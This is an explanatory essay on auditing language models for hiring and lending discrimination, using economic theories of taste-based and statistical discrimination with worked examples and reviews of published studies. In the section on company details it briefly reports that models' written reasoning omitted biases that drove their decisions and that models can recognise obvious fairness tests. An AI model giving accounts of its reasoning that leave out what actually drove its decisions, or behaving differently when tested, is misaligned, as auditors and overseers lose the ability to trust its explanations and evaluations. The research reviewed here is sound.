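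Researchers have begun to apply the terms "taste-based" and "statistical" discrimination to language models. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, inferred from a lending experiment that taste plays a substantial role in models' decisions, though such a role is hard to establish even in human decisions.

### Dislike, inference and mistaken belief

Gary Becker set out the taste-based account in 1957. A prejudiced firm acts as if workers from the disfavoured group cost more than they do, as Hull (2015) explains in *Tweaking Becker (1957)*. At a wage of w, the employer hires a worker from that group only if

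value of the worker's output ≥ w × (1 + d),

where d is the strength of the dislike. If the wage is $20 an hour and d is 0.1, the employer turns away anyone whose work is worth less than $22. Rejecting someone who would have produced $21 an hour costs the employer $1 an hour in profit.

Unprejudiced employers could hire the rejected workers and earn more, so Becker expected competition to reduce discrimination, according to Chicago Booth's *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination*. He didn't expect it to disappear, because customers can be prejudiced too. Kenneth Arrow objected that unprejudiced employers should eventually take over a competitive market entirely. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) treats this as the main theoretical criticism of Becker's model.

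Edmund Phelps's account, from 1972, needs no dislike. The employer sees an imperfect sign of ability, such as a test score, and combines it with a belief about the applicant's group:

expected productivity = k × score + (1 − k) × group average.

The weight k lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the score is more informative. Suppose k is 0.8 and two applicants both score 6.5, but the first comes from a group that averages 5 and the second from a group that averages 3. The employer expects 6.2 from the first applicant and 5.8 from the second. If the job requires 6, only the first applicant gets it.

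The formula applies equally when the employer is wrong about the group average. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, argue that economists have neglected this possibility. They reviewed 105 empirical studies of discrimination from ten economics journals. Of these, 65 discussed whether the cause was taste or statistical inference, but only 11 mentioned that beliefs might be inaccurate, and 7 tested whether they were.

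The table adapts a worked example from their paper. All three employers believe that group A's productivity averages 5 and require an expected productivity of 6 from its members, so they hire anyone from group A who scores at least 6.25. They differ in how they treat group B.

| Employer | Believed average of group B | True average of group B | Expected productivity required | Score group B needs |
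|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dislikes group B | 5 | 5 | 6.4 | 6.75 |
| Has an accurate belief | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6.75 |
| Has a mistaken belief | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6.75 |

An audit would get identical results from all three employers, because each demands an extra half point from group B. Measuring how well the workers perform would distinguish the second employer from the other two. But a researcher who found that the two groups perform equally well, and assumed that employers know this, would wrongly conclude that the third employer dislikes group B.

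### Whether more information closes the gap

Researchers usually test for statistical discrimination by telling employers more about each applicant. If the gap between groups shrinks, they conclude that beliefs about the groups contributed to it, because better-informed employers rely less on group averages.

Suppose the employers in the table see the average of two test scores instead of one score. The weight k rises from 0.8 to about 0.89. The extra score that group B needs falls from 0.5 to 0.25 for the two employers who rely on a low group average, but only to 0.45 for the employer who dislikes group B. As the number of tests grows, it would approach zero for the first two and 0.4 for the third, so adding test scores distinguishes employers who rely on a group average from the one who dislikes group B.

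It does so because the second score is the same kind of information as the first. Bohren and colleagues prove that adding a different kind of information doesn't identify taste, because an employer may think that a degree reveals more about one group and an exam result more about another. When gaps shrank or reversed after auditors gave a language model more information, the added information was usually of a new kind, such as a biography or a market price.

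When the decision is yes or no, the gap can also disappear because the new information is so favourable that even an employer who strongly dislikes one group accepts everyone. A gap that persists is also ambiguous, because it may come from a belief about something the new information doesn't cover. For example, an employer who knows every applicant's exam results can still believe that one group is less punctual.

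Asking employers what they believe is more direct. Bohren and colleagues recruited people to act as employers and bid for workers who had answered questions. The employers saw each worker's nationality, gender and age, along with details such as favourite films, but not the worker's results. They offered less to Americans than to Indians, and less to women than to men.

The Americans had done slightly better than the Indians, though the difference could be chance. If we assumed that employers' beliefs were accurate, we would have to attribute the lower offers to Americans to prejudice. But employers told the researchers that they expected Americans to do much worse, and this mistake explained most of the gap in offers. After learning each group's true average, employers changed their offers in the direction the facts implied. Bohren and colleagues suggest providing accurate information as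 a way to detect when people present dislike as a belief, since those who merely lacked the information should change their behaviour when they get it.

Van Borm, Lippens and Baert (2022), in *An Arab, an Asian, and a Black Guy Walk into a Job*, tested both explanations with 473 Americans who had hiring experience. Each rated five fictitious applicants on 22 statements covering stereotypes about ability and attitudes towards working with the person. The applicants' names suggested different ethnic groups but the same social class. Participants rated most groups similarly, although they thought Asian Americans more able and ambitious. Taken at face value, these ratings show little dislike or low expectation that could explain name effects. However, recruiters may not admit to either in a survey, and they lose nothing by rating applicants generously when the vacancy is invented.

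An auditor can also prompt a language model to predict how well each applicant will perform, but the predictions may not explain the model's decisions. In the Chilean surname study, models with strong associations between surnames and status scored applicants almost identically.

### The Heckman–Siegelman objection

James Heckman and Peter Siegelman pointed out in 1993 that a gap can arise merely because employers think one group varies more, even if they dislike neither group and believe both have the same average.

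Suppose an employer calls back every applicant whose estimated quality is at least 1, on a scale where both groups average 0. The résumés are identical, so the estimates differ only in how employers fill in what the résumé leaves out. If those estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for group A and 1.25 for group B, the callback rates are

group A: 1 − Φ(1 ÷ 1) = 15.9 percent

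group B: 1 − Φ(1 ÷ 1.25) = 21.2 percent,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The 5.3-point gap is larger than the 3.2 points that Bertrand and Mullainathan found.

Which group is favored depends on how strong the résumés are. If they were strong enough that employers rejected only applicants with an estimate below −1, the rates would be 84.1 percent for group A and 78.8 percent for group B. The more variable group has more members at both extremes, which helps it when employers are looking for exceptional people and hurts it when they are screening out bad ones. So a researcher could find discrimination against either group, or none, by changing the quality of the fictitious résumés.

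*Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) proposed a remedy that requires résumés that differ in quality. Suppose a stronger résumé adds 0.5 to every applicant's estimated quality.

| Group | Standard deviation | Callbacks, weaker résumé | Callbacks, stronger résumé |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| B | 1.25 | 21.2% | 34.5% |

The researcher knows the callback rates but not the standard deviations. From the rates, the researcher can calculate how far each group's average is below the cut-off, measured in that group's own standard deviations. The same improvement moves group A from 1.0 below to 0.5 below, and group B from 0.8 to 0.4. Group B's standard deviation is therefore 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25 times group A's. Multiplying group B's original 0.8 by 1.25 converts it to 1.0 of group A's standard deviations, the same distance as group A, so the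 researcher can conclude that employers valued the two groups equally.

This calculation assumes that a better résumé raises estimated quality by the same amount in both groups. The assumption would fail if employers thought a degree was worth less when a Black applicant held it. Researchers can partly test the assumption by comparing several qualifications, because the ratio should be about the same for each.

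Bertrand and Mullainathan had used stronger and weaker résumés, so Neumark could apply the method to their data. The usual analysis found that Black-associated names reduced callback rates by 3.0 percentage points. In the corrected analysis, employers' lower valuation of these applicants lowered their callback rates by 7.0 to 8.6 points, depending on the controls used, but a wider spread in their unobserved characteristics offset most of that reduction. By these estimates, the original experiment understated discrimination.

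The corrected estimate of 8.6 points is imprecise, with a standard error of 3.8, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 16 points. The difference in spread was also not statistically significant. The results still make it less likely that unequal spread created the 2004 gap, since the estimates suggest that it made the gap look smaller. They don't show that dislike explains the corrected gap, because, as Neumark notes, that figure still combines taste with any belief that one group is less productive on average.

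The objection is weaker for audits of language models, because an auditor can ask for a rating or an interest rate and compare averages without any cut-off. It still needs checking in yes-or-no audits. In Gao, Jiang and Yan's audit, GPT-3.5-turbo answered yes for 91 percent of candidates and favoured White-associated names, while most later models answered yes for about half or fewer and tended to favour Black-associated ones. A wider spread for Black-associated names would produce that pattern.

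A difference in spread is an unlikely explanation, however. Assuming a bell curve, GPT-3.5-turbo's gap would require a spread only about 10 percent wider for Black-associated names, but Llama 3.1 8B's would require one nearly 50 percent wider, because its yes rate is close to half, where differences in spread have little effect. GLM-5.1's yes rate was 65 percent and it favoured Black-associated names, so its White-associated names would need the wider spread.

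Neumark's assumption of equal value may also fail in language models. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.0 Flash score 10,800 invented freelancers against 16 project descriptions. On a ten-point scale, a woman's name or an Arabic man's name changed the score by no more than 0.002 points on average, while too little experience lowered it by up to 2.25 points. But signs of competence affected the score by different amounts depending on the name. An auditor who applied Neumark's method to such a model could mistake these different effects for a difference in spread.

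### The case for taste in lending decisions

Cook and Kazinnik tested five openly available models from 2024 on simulated mortgage applications. They drew 197 financial profiles from a distribution that matched real applications and gave each model every profile twice, once for a Black applicant and once for a White one. A short prompt included only race and credit score. A longer one added income, loan size, loan-to-value ratio, and debt-to-income ratio.

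In a second version, the prompt named the applicant's university instead of their race. The university was either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, where less than 1 percent of students are Black. No version used personal names. The table shows how much more interest, in hundredths of a percentage point, the model charged the applicant who was Black or had attended Howard. A negative number means that applicant paid less.

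| Model | Race stated, short prompt | Race stated, full prompt | University, short prompt | University, full prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 5 | 42 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 32 | 1 | 16 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 20 | 14 | 27 | 1 |
| Command R | −97 | 23 | −13 | 12 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 16 | 24 | 12 |

With the full prompt, every model charged the Black or Howard applicant more on average. Cook and Kazinnik cite this systematic disadvantage as evidence of taste-based discrimination, but concede that they have no clean way to tell which cause matters most. All three employers in the earlier example would also produce a systematic disadvantage. If a model predicted that Black borrowers would default more often, it would charge them more even without a taste for discrimination.

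They conclude that the gap narrowed when the prompt contained more information, and that this is consistent with statistical discrimination. The table doesn't show a general narrowing. When the prompt stated race, the average gap shrank in two models, grew in two, and in Command R changed from a large advantage for Black applicants to a disadvantage. However, four of the five models gave the two applicants different rates less often with the full prompt. Even a consistent narrowing would have been inconclusive, because the added facts were of a different kind from the credit score.

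Their other argument for taste-based discrimination is better. They told Mistral's model that it was a White, Black or Latino loan officer. With the short prompt and the applicant's race stated, the "White officer" charged Black applicants 0.31 points more than White ones, and the "Black officer" charged them 0.37 points less. A preference for one's own group would reverse the gap in this way, but beliefs about default alone shouldn't, because an applicant's chance of defaulting doesn't depend on the lender's race.

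But the instruction asked the model to play a part. It may have reproduced how people write about Black and White loan officers, which would be a prediction about lenders rather than a preference of its own. The reversal also disappeared with the full prompt, where the gap went against Black applicants under both officers, by 14 hundredths for the White officer and 7 hundredths for the Black one. Reading the reversal as evidence of taste requires explaining why a few financial details removed it.

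Mistral's approvals are also hard to explain as simple dislike. At low credit scores, it charged Black applicants more but was more likely to approve them. We would expect a lender who disliked dealing with Black customers to be less likely to approve them.

Cook and Kazinnik also found a pattern in each model's internal calculations that corresponds to race, and adjusting it reduced the gap by about a third on average. So the models' representation of race contributes to the gap. That still doesn't show whether the discrimination is taste-based or statistical, because a model could use the same representation to apply a fixed penalty or to infer risk. The university version is also harder to interpret because Brigham Young's students are almost all Latter-day Saints, so the model may have been responding to religion.

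A better test would ask the model for each applicant's probability of default as well as an interest rate. If two applicants got the same probability but different interest rates, beliefs about default would be a less likely explanation for the gap. The auditor could then give the model the true default rates and see whether the gap in interest rates changed, as Bohren and colleagues did with people.

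### How much weight the evidence supports

A simple comparison of two groups can't show whether a model gives a clue more weight than it should. In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) built a task in which they knew exactly how much weight each clue should get, and used it to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.7-max and GPT-5.6 Terra.

The models saw two simulated patients and chose which should have priority. In the main version, twelve numbers described each patient. Eight always helped predict the patient's medical risk. The other four tended to be higher in one of two hidden groups, and the researchers controlled whether those four also predicted risk. The prompt contained no names and never mentioned the groups. It included 80 example patients with their risk scores, from which the model could learn which numbers predicted risk.

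For each pair, the researchers changed one patient's four group-linked fields to the values the patient would have had in the other group, and measured how much this changed the model's probability of choosing that patient. They then made the same changes for a Bayesian linear regression fitted to the same 80 examples. This kind of regression starts with a rough estimate of each field's importance and updates it using the examples, so it shows how much weight the evidence supports giving each field.

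When the four fields predicted nothing, the regression's average response was zero, but the models' choices still changed by 21 points for Claude, 24 for DeepSeek, 25 for Qwen and 29 for GPT. The researchers then made the fields more informative in steps, until the regression's response reached 23 points. Across Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen, the response rose by only 0.05 points for each one-point rise in the regression's. A repeated measurement of GPT gave 0.28 points, far short of the 1 point that would match the regression.

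DeepSeek's response was 24 points when the evidence supported 0 and 21 points when it supported 23. An audit that tested only the second condition would have made the response look like nearly accurate statistical discrimination, even though it didn't track the evidence.

A model can't dislike a group it has never been told about, even if its response stays the same whatever the evidence, which economists would take as a sign of taste. Wu and Xiao replaced the group-linked numbers with labels, either "level 1" to "level 4" or arbitrary pairs of letters with the same meaning. Claude's response was 8.6 points with the ordered labels and −1.5 with the arbitrary ones, and Qwen's was 26.8 and 10.1. GPT and DeepSeek differed in the same direction, though DeepSeek's difference could be chance. The models seem to have treated a higher level as a sign of greater need, which would explain part of the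 effect.

That is closer to a mistaken belief, but the standard way of correcting one didn't work, even though the 80 examples contained the information needed. Under Bohren and colleagues' test, this failure to adjust would count as a sign of dislike. But a language model might fail to adjust simply because it is bad at extracting a statistical pattern from a long list of numbers.

Names are only partly comparable to these fields, because a name has no higher or lower value and the model learned its associations during training instead of from examples in the prompt. The closest thing to a name in the study is a patient's insurer, which Wu and Xiao tested on Claude with real hospital records. Changing a patient's insurer and route of admission to ones drawn from the other racial group's distribution altered the choice by only 0.2 points on average. But when they changed the insurer from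 Blue Cross to Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, and made that information useful, the choice changed by 40.3 points, while the true scoring rule supported a change of 10.4. An unordered label that suggests poverty can therefore have far too much influence, at least in one model and one task.

An auditor could adapt the design to names by including records of past employees in the prompt. In one version, performance would be unrelated to names, and in the other, people with one group's names would perform better. A model that used names statistically and learned from the records would respond less to names in the first version than in the second. This comparison would help diagnose the model, not set an acceptable level of reliance on names, because racial signals should have no influence on hiring, whatever they predict.

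### Whether a language model can have a taste

In Becker's account, a prejudiced employer gives up profit to avoid people he dislikes. A language model earns no profit and doesn't have to work beside anyone it recommends, so it isn't clear what it would mean for the model to pay for its prejudice. The employer who uses the model bears the cost when it rejects good candidates. A rival could gain by hiring them, in his account, but a rival who screens applicants with the same model would probably reject them too.

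The taste explanation is also incomplete. Becker's theory assumes that the preference exists and doesn't explain where it comes from, as the Open University's *Becker's 'employer taste' model* notes. Economists can often leave that question to psychologists, but the developer of a language model needs to know the source to decide what to repair. The same gap could arise because the model repeats attitudes in its training text, applies a real correlation it learned there, or picked up a preference from the people who ranked its answers in post-training.

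The audit results give some reason to look first at how the models were trained. Many recent models slightly favour Black-associated names in hiring. They would favour White-associated names if they had copied the preferences of employers in the field experiments, or if they had inferred ability from the lower average test scores that Kreisman and Smith found among students with distinctively Black names. Gaebler and colleagues suggested that post-training may have overcorrected, which would fit the results better, but nobody has tested this directly.

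A single taste would also not easily explain Törnberg's labelling results, in which models rated people with Black-associated names as both more hireable and less self-disciplined. Post-training might have changed how models answer a familiar question about hiring while leaving a stereotype about self-discipline in place. The models could also have produced this mix of ratings by imitating different kinds of text.

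The economists' terms can still describe what a model does, whether or not the model feels anything. In Bohren and colleagues' framework, discrimination is a property of behaviour, and tastes and beliefs are quantities that researchers use to explain it. An employer can also use the distinction between tastes and beliefs without knowing how the model was trained. Asking applicants for more documents might help if the model's penalty for a name shrinks as relevant evidence of the same kind accumulates, but it won't help if the penalty stays the same however much of that evidence the file contains.

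For language models, "a fixed penalty" and "a penalty that shrinks with evidence" are better descriptions than "taste" and "belief" because they describe only what an auditor can measure. Wu and Xiao's models responded in a nearly fixed way to fields that merely looked like a scale. If a researcher had called that response a taste, the developer would have looked for prejudice against a group that never appeared in the prompt.

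## What an audit result says about bias it did not test

Applicants reveal their race and gender in many ways besides their names. They may tick a box on a form, mention a women's college or write in a dialect, and a model that treats Emily and Lakisha alike could still respond to any of these. A result for names may not hold for other cues, other prompts or real applicants, though people often cite name audits as evidence about bias in general.

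### Dialect and writing style

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts the matched guise, a method from linguistics in which listeners hear the same message in two dialects and describe each speaker. The researchers gave five models short texts in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race. The models described the writers of African American English more negatively than Americans had described Black people in any recorded experiment. When asked about Black people directly, the models gave much more favourable descriptions.

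The models also matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7 percent of those who wrote in African American English and 62.1 percent of the others. An auditor who only stated the defendants' race could easily have missed this.

The newest of the five models was GPT-4, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. The text was also unrelated to the crime, so the models had little besides dialect to base their answers on. Dialect suggests class and education as well as race, so a gap between dialects is hard to interpret for the same reason as a gap between names.

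Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, took 8,011 conversations that 1,396 real people had with chatbots and added a question to the end of each one. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B then answered these questions, which covered medicine, law, politics, government benefits and starting salaries. The facts in the added questions did not depend on who had written the earlier messages.

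Llama 3 answered nearly half the medical questions differently for Black and White users, compared with about 5 percent expected by chance. Both models were also sensitive to age, religion and region. They recommended lower pay for non-White users than for White users, and higher pay for women than for men. In the name-based audits by Nghiem and colleagues and by Gerszberg and colleagues, models mostly suggested higher pay for men. These studies tested different models, but an auditor who assumed that writing style would produce the same gender pay gap as names could get its direction wrong.

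However, Kearney and colleagues didn't vary one feature at a time. Real conversations differ in subject as well as style, so some of the differences in the answers may come from what people had been discussing. Because the same conversations came before every question, a few unusual ones could also have affected many answers.

Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tried to keep the content fixed. Two models rewrote American consumers' complaints about financial firms in 36 styles that suggested different ages, levels of education, social classes and places. Three systems then decided whether the complainant should get money, some other remedy or nothing. In the final test on 1,000 new complaints, older, college-educated and higher-class styles did slightly better, but no gap in the share receiving money exceeded 0.5 percentage points. Half a point can still matter when payments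 are rare. If a system pays out on 9 percent of complaints, half a point is about one payment in eighteen.

Individual decisions were less stable than these small gaps suggest. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6 to 6.3 percent of the time. In the one system where Priest could break down the variation, the intended styles explained only about 1.6 percent of the differences between versions. Most of the rest came from incidental wording, which model did the rewriting, and the order of the options. Some rewrites may also have changed the facts, since two other models flagged material changes in 3.3 and 11.7 percent of the rewrites they checked.

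The content of the conversations may therefore partly explain Kearney and colleagues' stronger results, although the tasks and models also differ. The small gaps Priest found don't contradict Hofmann and colleagues' findings, because none of the 36 styles was designed to represent a racial dialect.

### Stated gender and gendered names

*Automating inequality?*, a November 2026 study in the journal PNAS, compared stating an applicant's gender to a model with implying it through a name. The design came from a project that Elass (2024) preregistered in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, which tells models that a job seeker is a woman, that the job seeker is a man, or neither. According to El Comercio's *La IA refleja estereotipos de género al hacer currículos*, the models' pay recommendations reproduced each occupation's real gender gap when the application stated gender. The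 pattern was weaker when only a name indicated gender, and it varied between models.

Audits of other decisions have also found larger effects for stated traits. In Bowen and colleagues' mortgage audit, stating an applicant's race produced a much larger approval gap than signaling it with a name. Rozado found that models' slight preference for women shrank when the name was the only gender label in the file. Weak recognition is a less convincing explanation for gender than for race, because most common first names clearly indicate gender. Whatever the reason, an auditor who has tested only names shouldn't assume that the gap will be as small when an application form states the trait.

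The PNAS researchers also found that a résumé's wording can signal gender even after the name is removed. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) reports that six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with gender assigned at random. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify the intended gender 81 percent of the time. El Comercio reports that the women's résumés had 31.1 percent more terms about language skills and 5.1 percent fewer terms associated with ambitious positions.

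A name-substitution audit changes only the name and keeps the rest of the résumé's wording the same. But if a woman has a model write her résumé, both her name and the model's wording may affect how she is judged, and the audit measures only the effect of the name.

An audit that pooled all occupations would have found an average gender gap in screening scores close to zero, because the models favoured women in occupations where most workers are women and men in occupations where most are men. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, puts the difference at about 2.7 percent of the score in the most segregated occupations. Where fewer than a tenth of workers are women, a female candidate was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening.

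Carrasco Farré also notes that asking the models to be neutral hardly helped, while asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20 percent. An employer therefore can't assume that an instruction will cancel the gap an audit found.

### Company details and written reasoning

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether a null result holds under a more realistic prompt. In simple hiring tests, telling a model not to discriminate had removed the gap. Karvonen and Marks added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates.

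Gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates then appeared in both commercial and openly available models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

The added details may not have created all of this bias. If the models accepted nearly everyone under the simple prompt, the stricter standard could have exposed a preference that was already there. A company's description of its culture could also affect the bias directly, particularly if it mentions diversity. The distinction may not matter much to an employer, because the simple test would have given false reassurance either way. Models can also recognize obvious fairness tests, which is another reason to use a prompt close to the employer's own.

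Karvonen and Marks also examined the reasoning that models wrote before deciding and found no sign of the bias. This is good evidence against relying on written reasoning to detect discrimination. If changing the race or gender signals moves the interview rate by 12 percentage points, at least 12 candidates in 100 must get a different decision. A complete account of the reasons would mention race or gender in at least some of those cases.

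Removing the names wouldn't have been enough either, because models also inferred race from details such as a candidate's college, and became biased as a result. Karvonen and Marks had more success when they identified the patterns in the models' internal calculations that corresponded to race and gender, and neutralised them. The gaps usually fell below 1 percent and always below 2.5 percent, which suggests that they depended more on the models' representations of race and gender than on something incidental, such as how many tokens a name takes up. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a pattern that tracks race may also track class.

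A model's treatment of a group can also change during use. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a game in which language models assigned candidates from four invented groups to jobs and then learned whether each hire had succeeded. The models developed biases about the groups even though every candidate was equally likely to succeed in every job. An audit that sends each application in a separate request would miss this, because the model never sees the results of earlier decisions. The finding matters much more for a recruiting system that keeps a record of past hires than for one that starts afresh with each applicant.

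### Associations and decisions

Some researchers look for hidden bias by testing a model's associations. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted a psychological test that measures associations people may not admit to. They gave a model two names, such as Ben and Julia, and a list of words, and asked it to write one of the names beside each word. The score is

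(share of Ben's words that fit the stereotype) + (share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype) − 1.

Suppose the list has eight words about careers and eight about the home. If the model gives Ben seven career words and one home word, and Julia the reverse, the score is 7/8 + 7/8 − 1 = 0.75. If the model splits each group of words evenly between the two names, the score is zero.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models post-trained to avoid prejudice. The models usually rejected stereotypes when asked about them directly, but showed widespread stereotypical associations involving race, gender, religion and health.

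The researchers then had models decide between two people, for example which should lead a workshop on management and which a workshop on running a home. These decisions also tended to follow stereotypes, and the word test predicted them better than a comparison of embeddings did. This seems to conflict with the Chilean surname study, in which strong associations didn't predict decisions.

The difference probably comes from the tasks. The models in Bai and colleagues' study had to divide two roles between two people with little relevant evidence about either, which makes the decision almost another association test. The models that assessed the Chilean applicants scored them one at a time and had evidence about each. A word test may therefore be a useful warning about decisions made with little information, such as suggesting who might suit a task, but it can't replace an audit of résumé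 scoring.

Gerszberg and colleagues argue that measuring a model's underlying bias requires asking many kinds of questions, including some the model rarely encounters in use. This makes sense for a researcher studying what a model has learned, but less sense for an employer choosing a screening tool.

### Outcomes for real applicants

A Stanford study published in May 2026 measured how often one company's screening tool recommended real applicants from each group, which a name-substitution audit can't predict. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* describes 4 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,700 job postings at 150 employers. The tool had assessed every application and told the employer whether to consider the person.

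The researchers found that 26 percent of Black applicants and 15 percent of Asian applicants had applied to a position where the tool's recommendations failed the four-fifths rule for their group. Many of these applicants may have been recommended anyway. If the tool had recommended Black and Asian applicants as often as the most-recommended group, 40,000 more of their applications would have advanced, or 1 percent of all applications in the study.

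When the researchers pooled all the positions, the adverse impact disappeared. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply for a warehouse job, and the same numbers apply for a finance job. The tool recommends 60 percent of the Black applicants for the warehouse job and 20 percent for the finance job, and 40 percent of the White applicants for each. Both groups have an overall rate of 40 percent, although Black applicants are half as likely as White applicants to be recommended for the finance job. The gender gaps in the PNAS study cancelled out across occupations in the same way.

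These differences aren't name effects, because nobody changed the names on otherwise identical applications. Real applicants differ in experience, education and everything else the tool considers. Suppose a tool rejects anyone who has been out of work for six months and recommends everyone else, and 40 percent of Black applicants and 20 percent of White applicants have been out of work that long. It would recommend 60 percent of Black applicants and 80 percent of White applicants, even if their names were changed. The ratio of those rates is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule.

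The tool may not have been a language model either. Stanford HAI refers to "machine learning models" that make predictions, which could also describe many other systems, including some that score questionnaire answers and never process a name. The study is strong evidence that automated screening can produce unequal outcomes, but it doesn't show how often language models do so.

The researchers also report that the tool rejected the same people wherever they applied. A name-substitution audit that finds no average gap between groups could still miss this problem, because it doesn't follow one person's applications across employers.

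### Wording the conclusion

Suppose an auditor tests one version of a model on 1,000 résumés, using 100 Black-associated names and 100 White-associated names matched on perceived class, age and rarity. If the audit finds a gap, the auditor could write:

- "With this prompt and these résumés, the model said yes 2.1 percentage points less often under Black-associated names than under White-associated names, with a 95 percent interval from 1.2 to 3.0 that allows for the choice of names."
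- "Because we matched the lists on perceived class, age and rarity, perceived race is the most likely cause, but we don't know whether the model would respond in the same way to a stated race, a dialect or a college."

If the audit instead passes an equivalence test with a margin of one point, the auditor could write:

- "With this prompt and these résumés, any average gap between Black- and White-associated names like these is probably smaller than one percentage point in either direction."
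- "We didn't test other signals of race, other prompts or real applicants, so this result doesn't show that the model is free of racial bias or that an employer using it would select Black and White applicants at similar rates."
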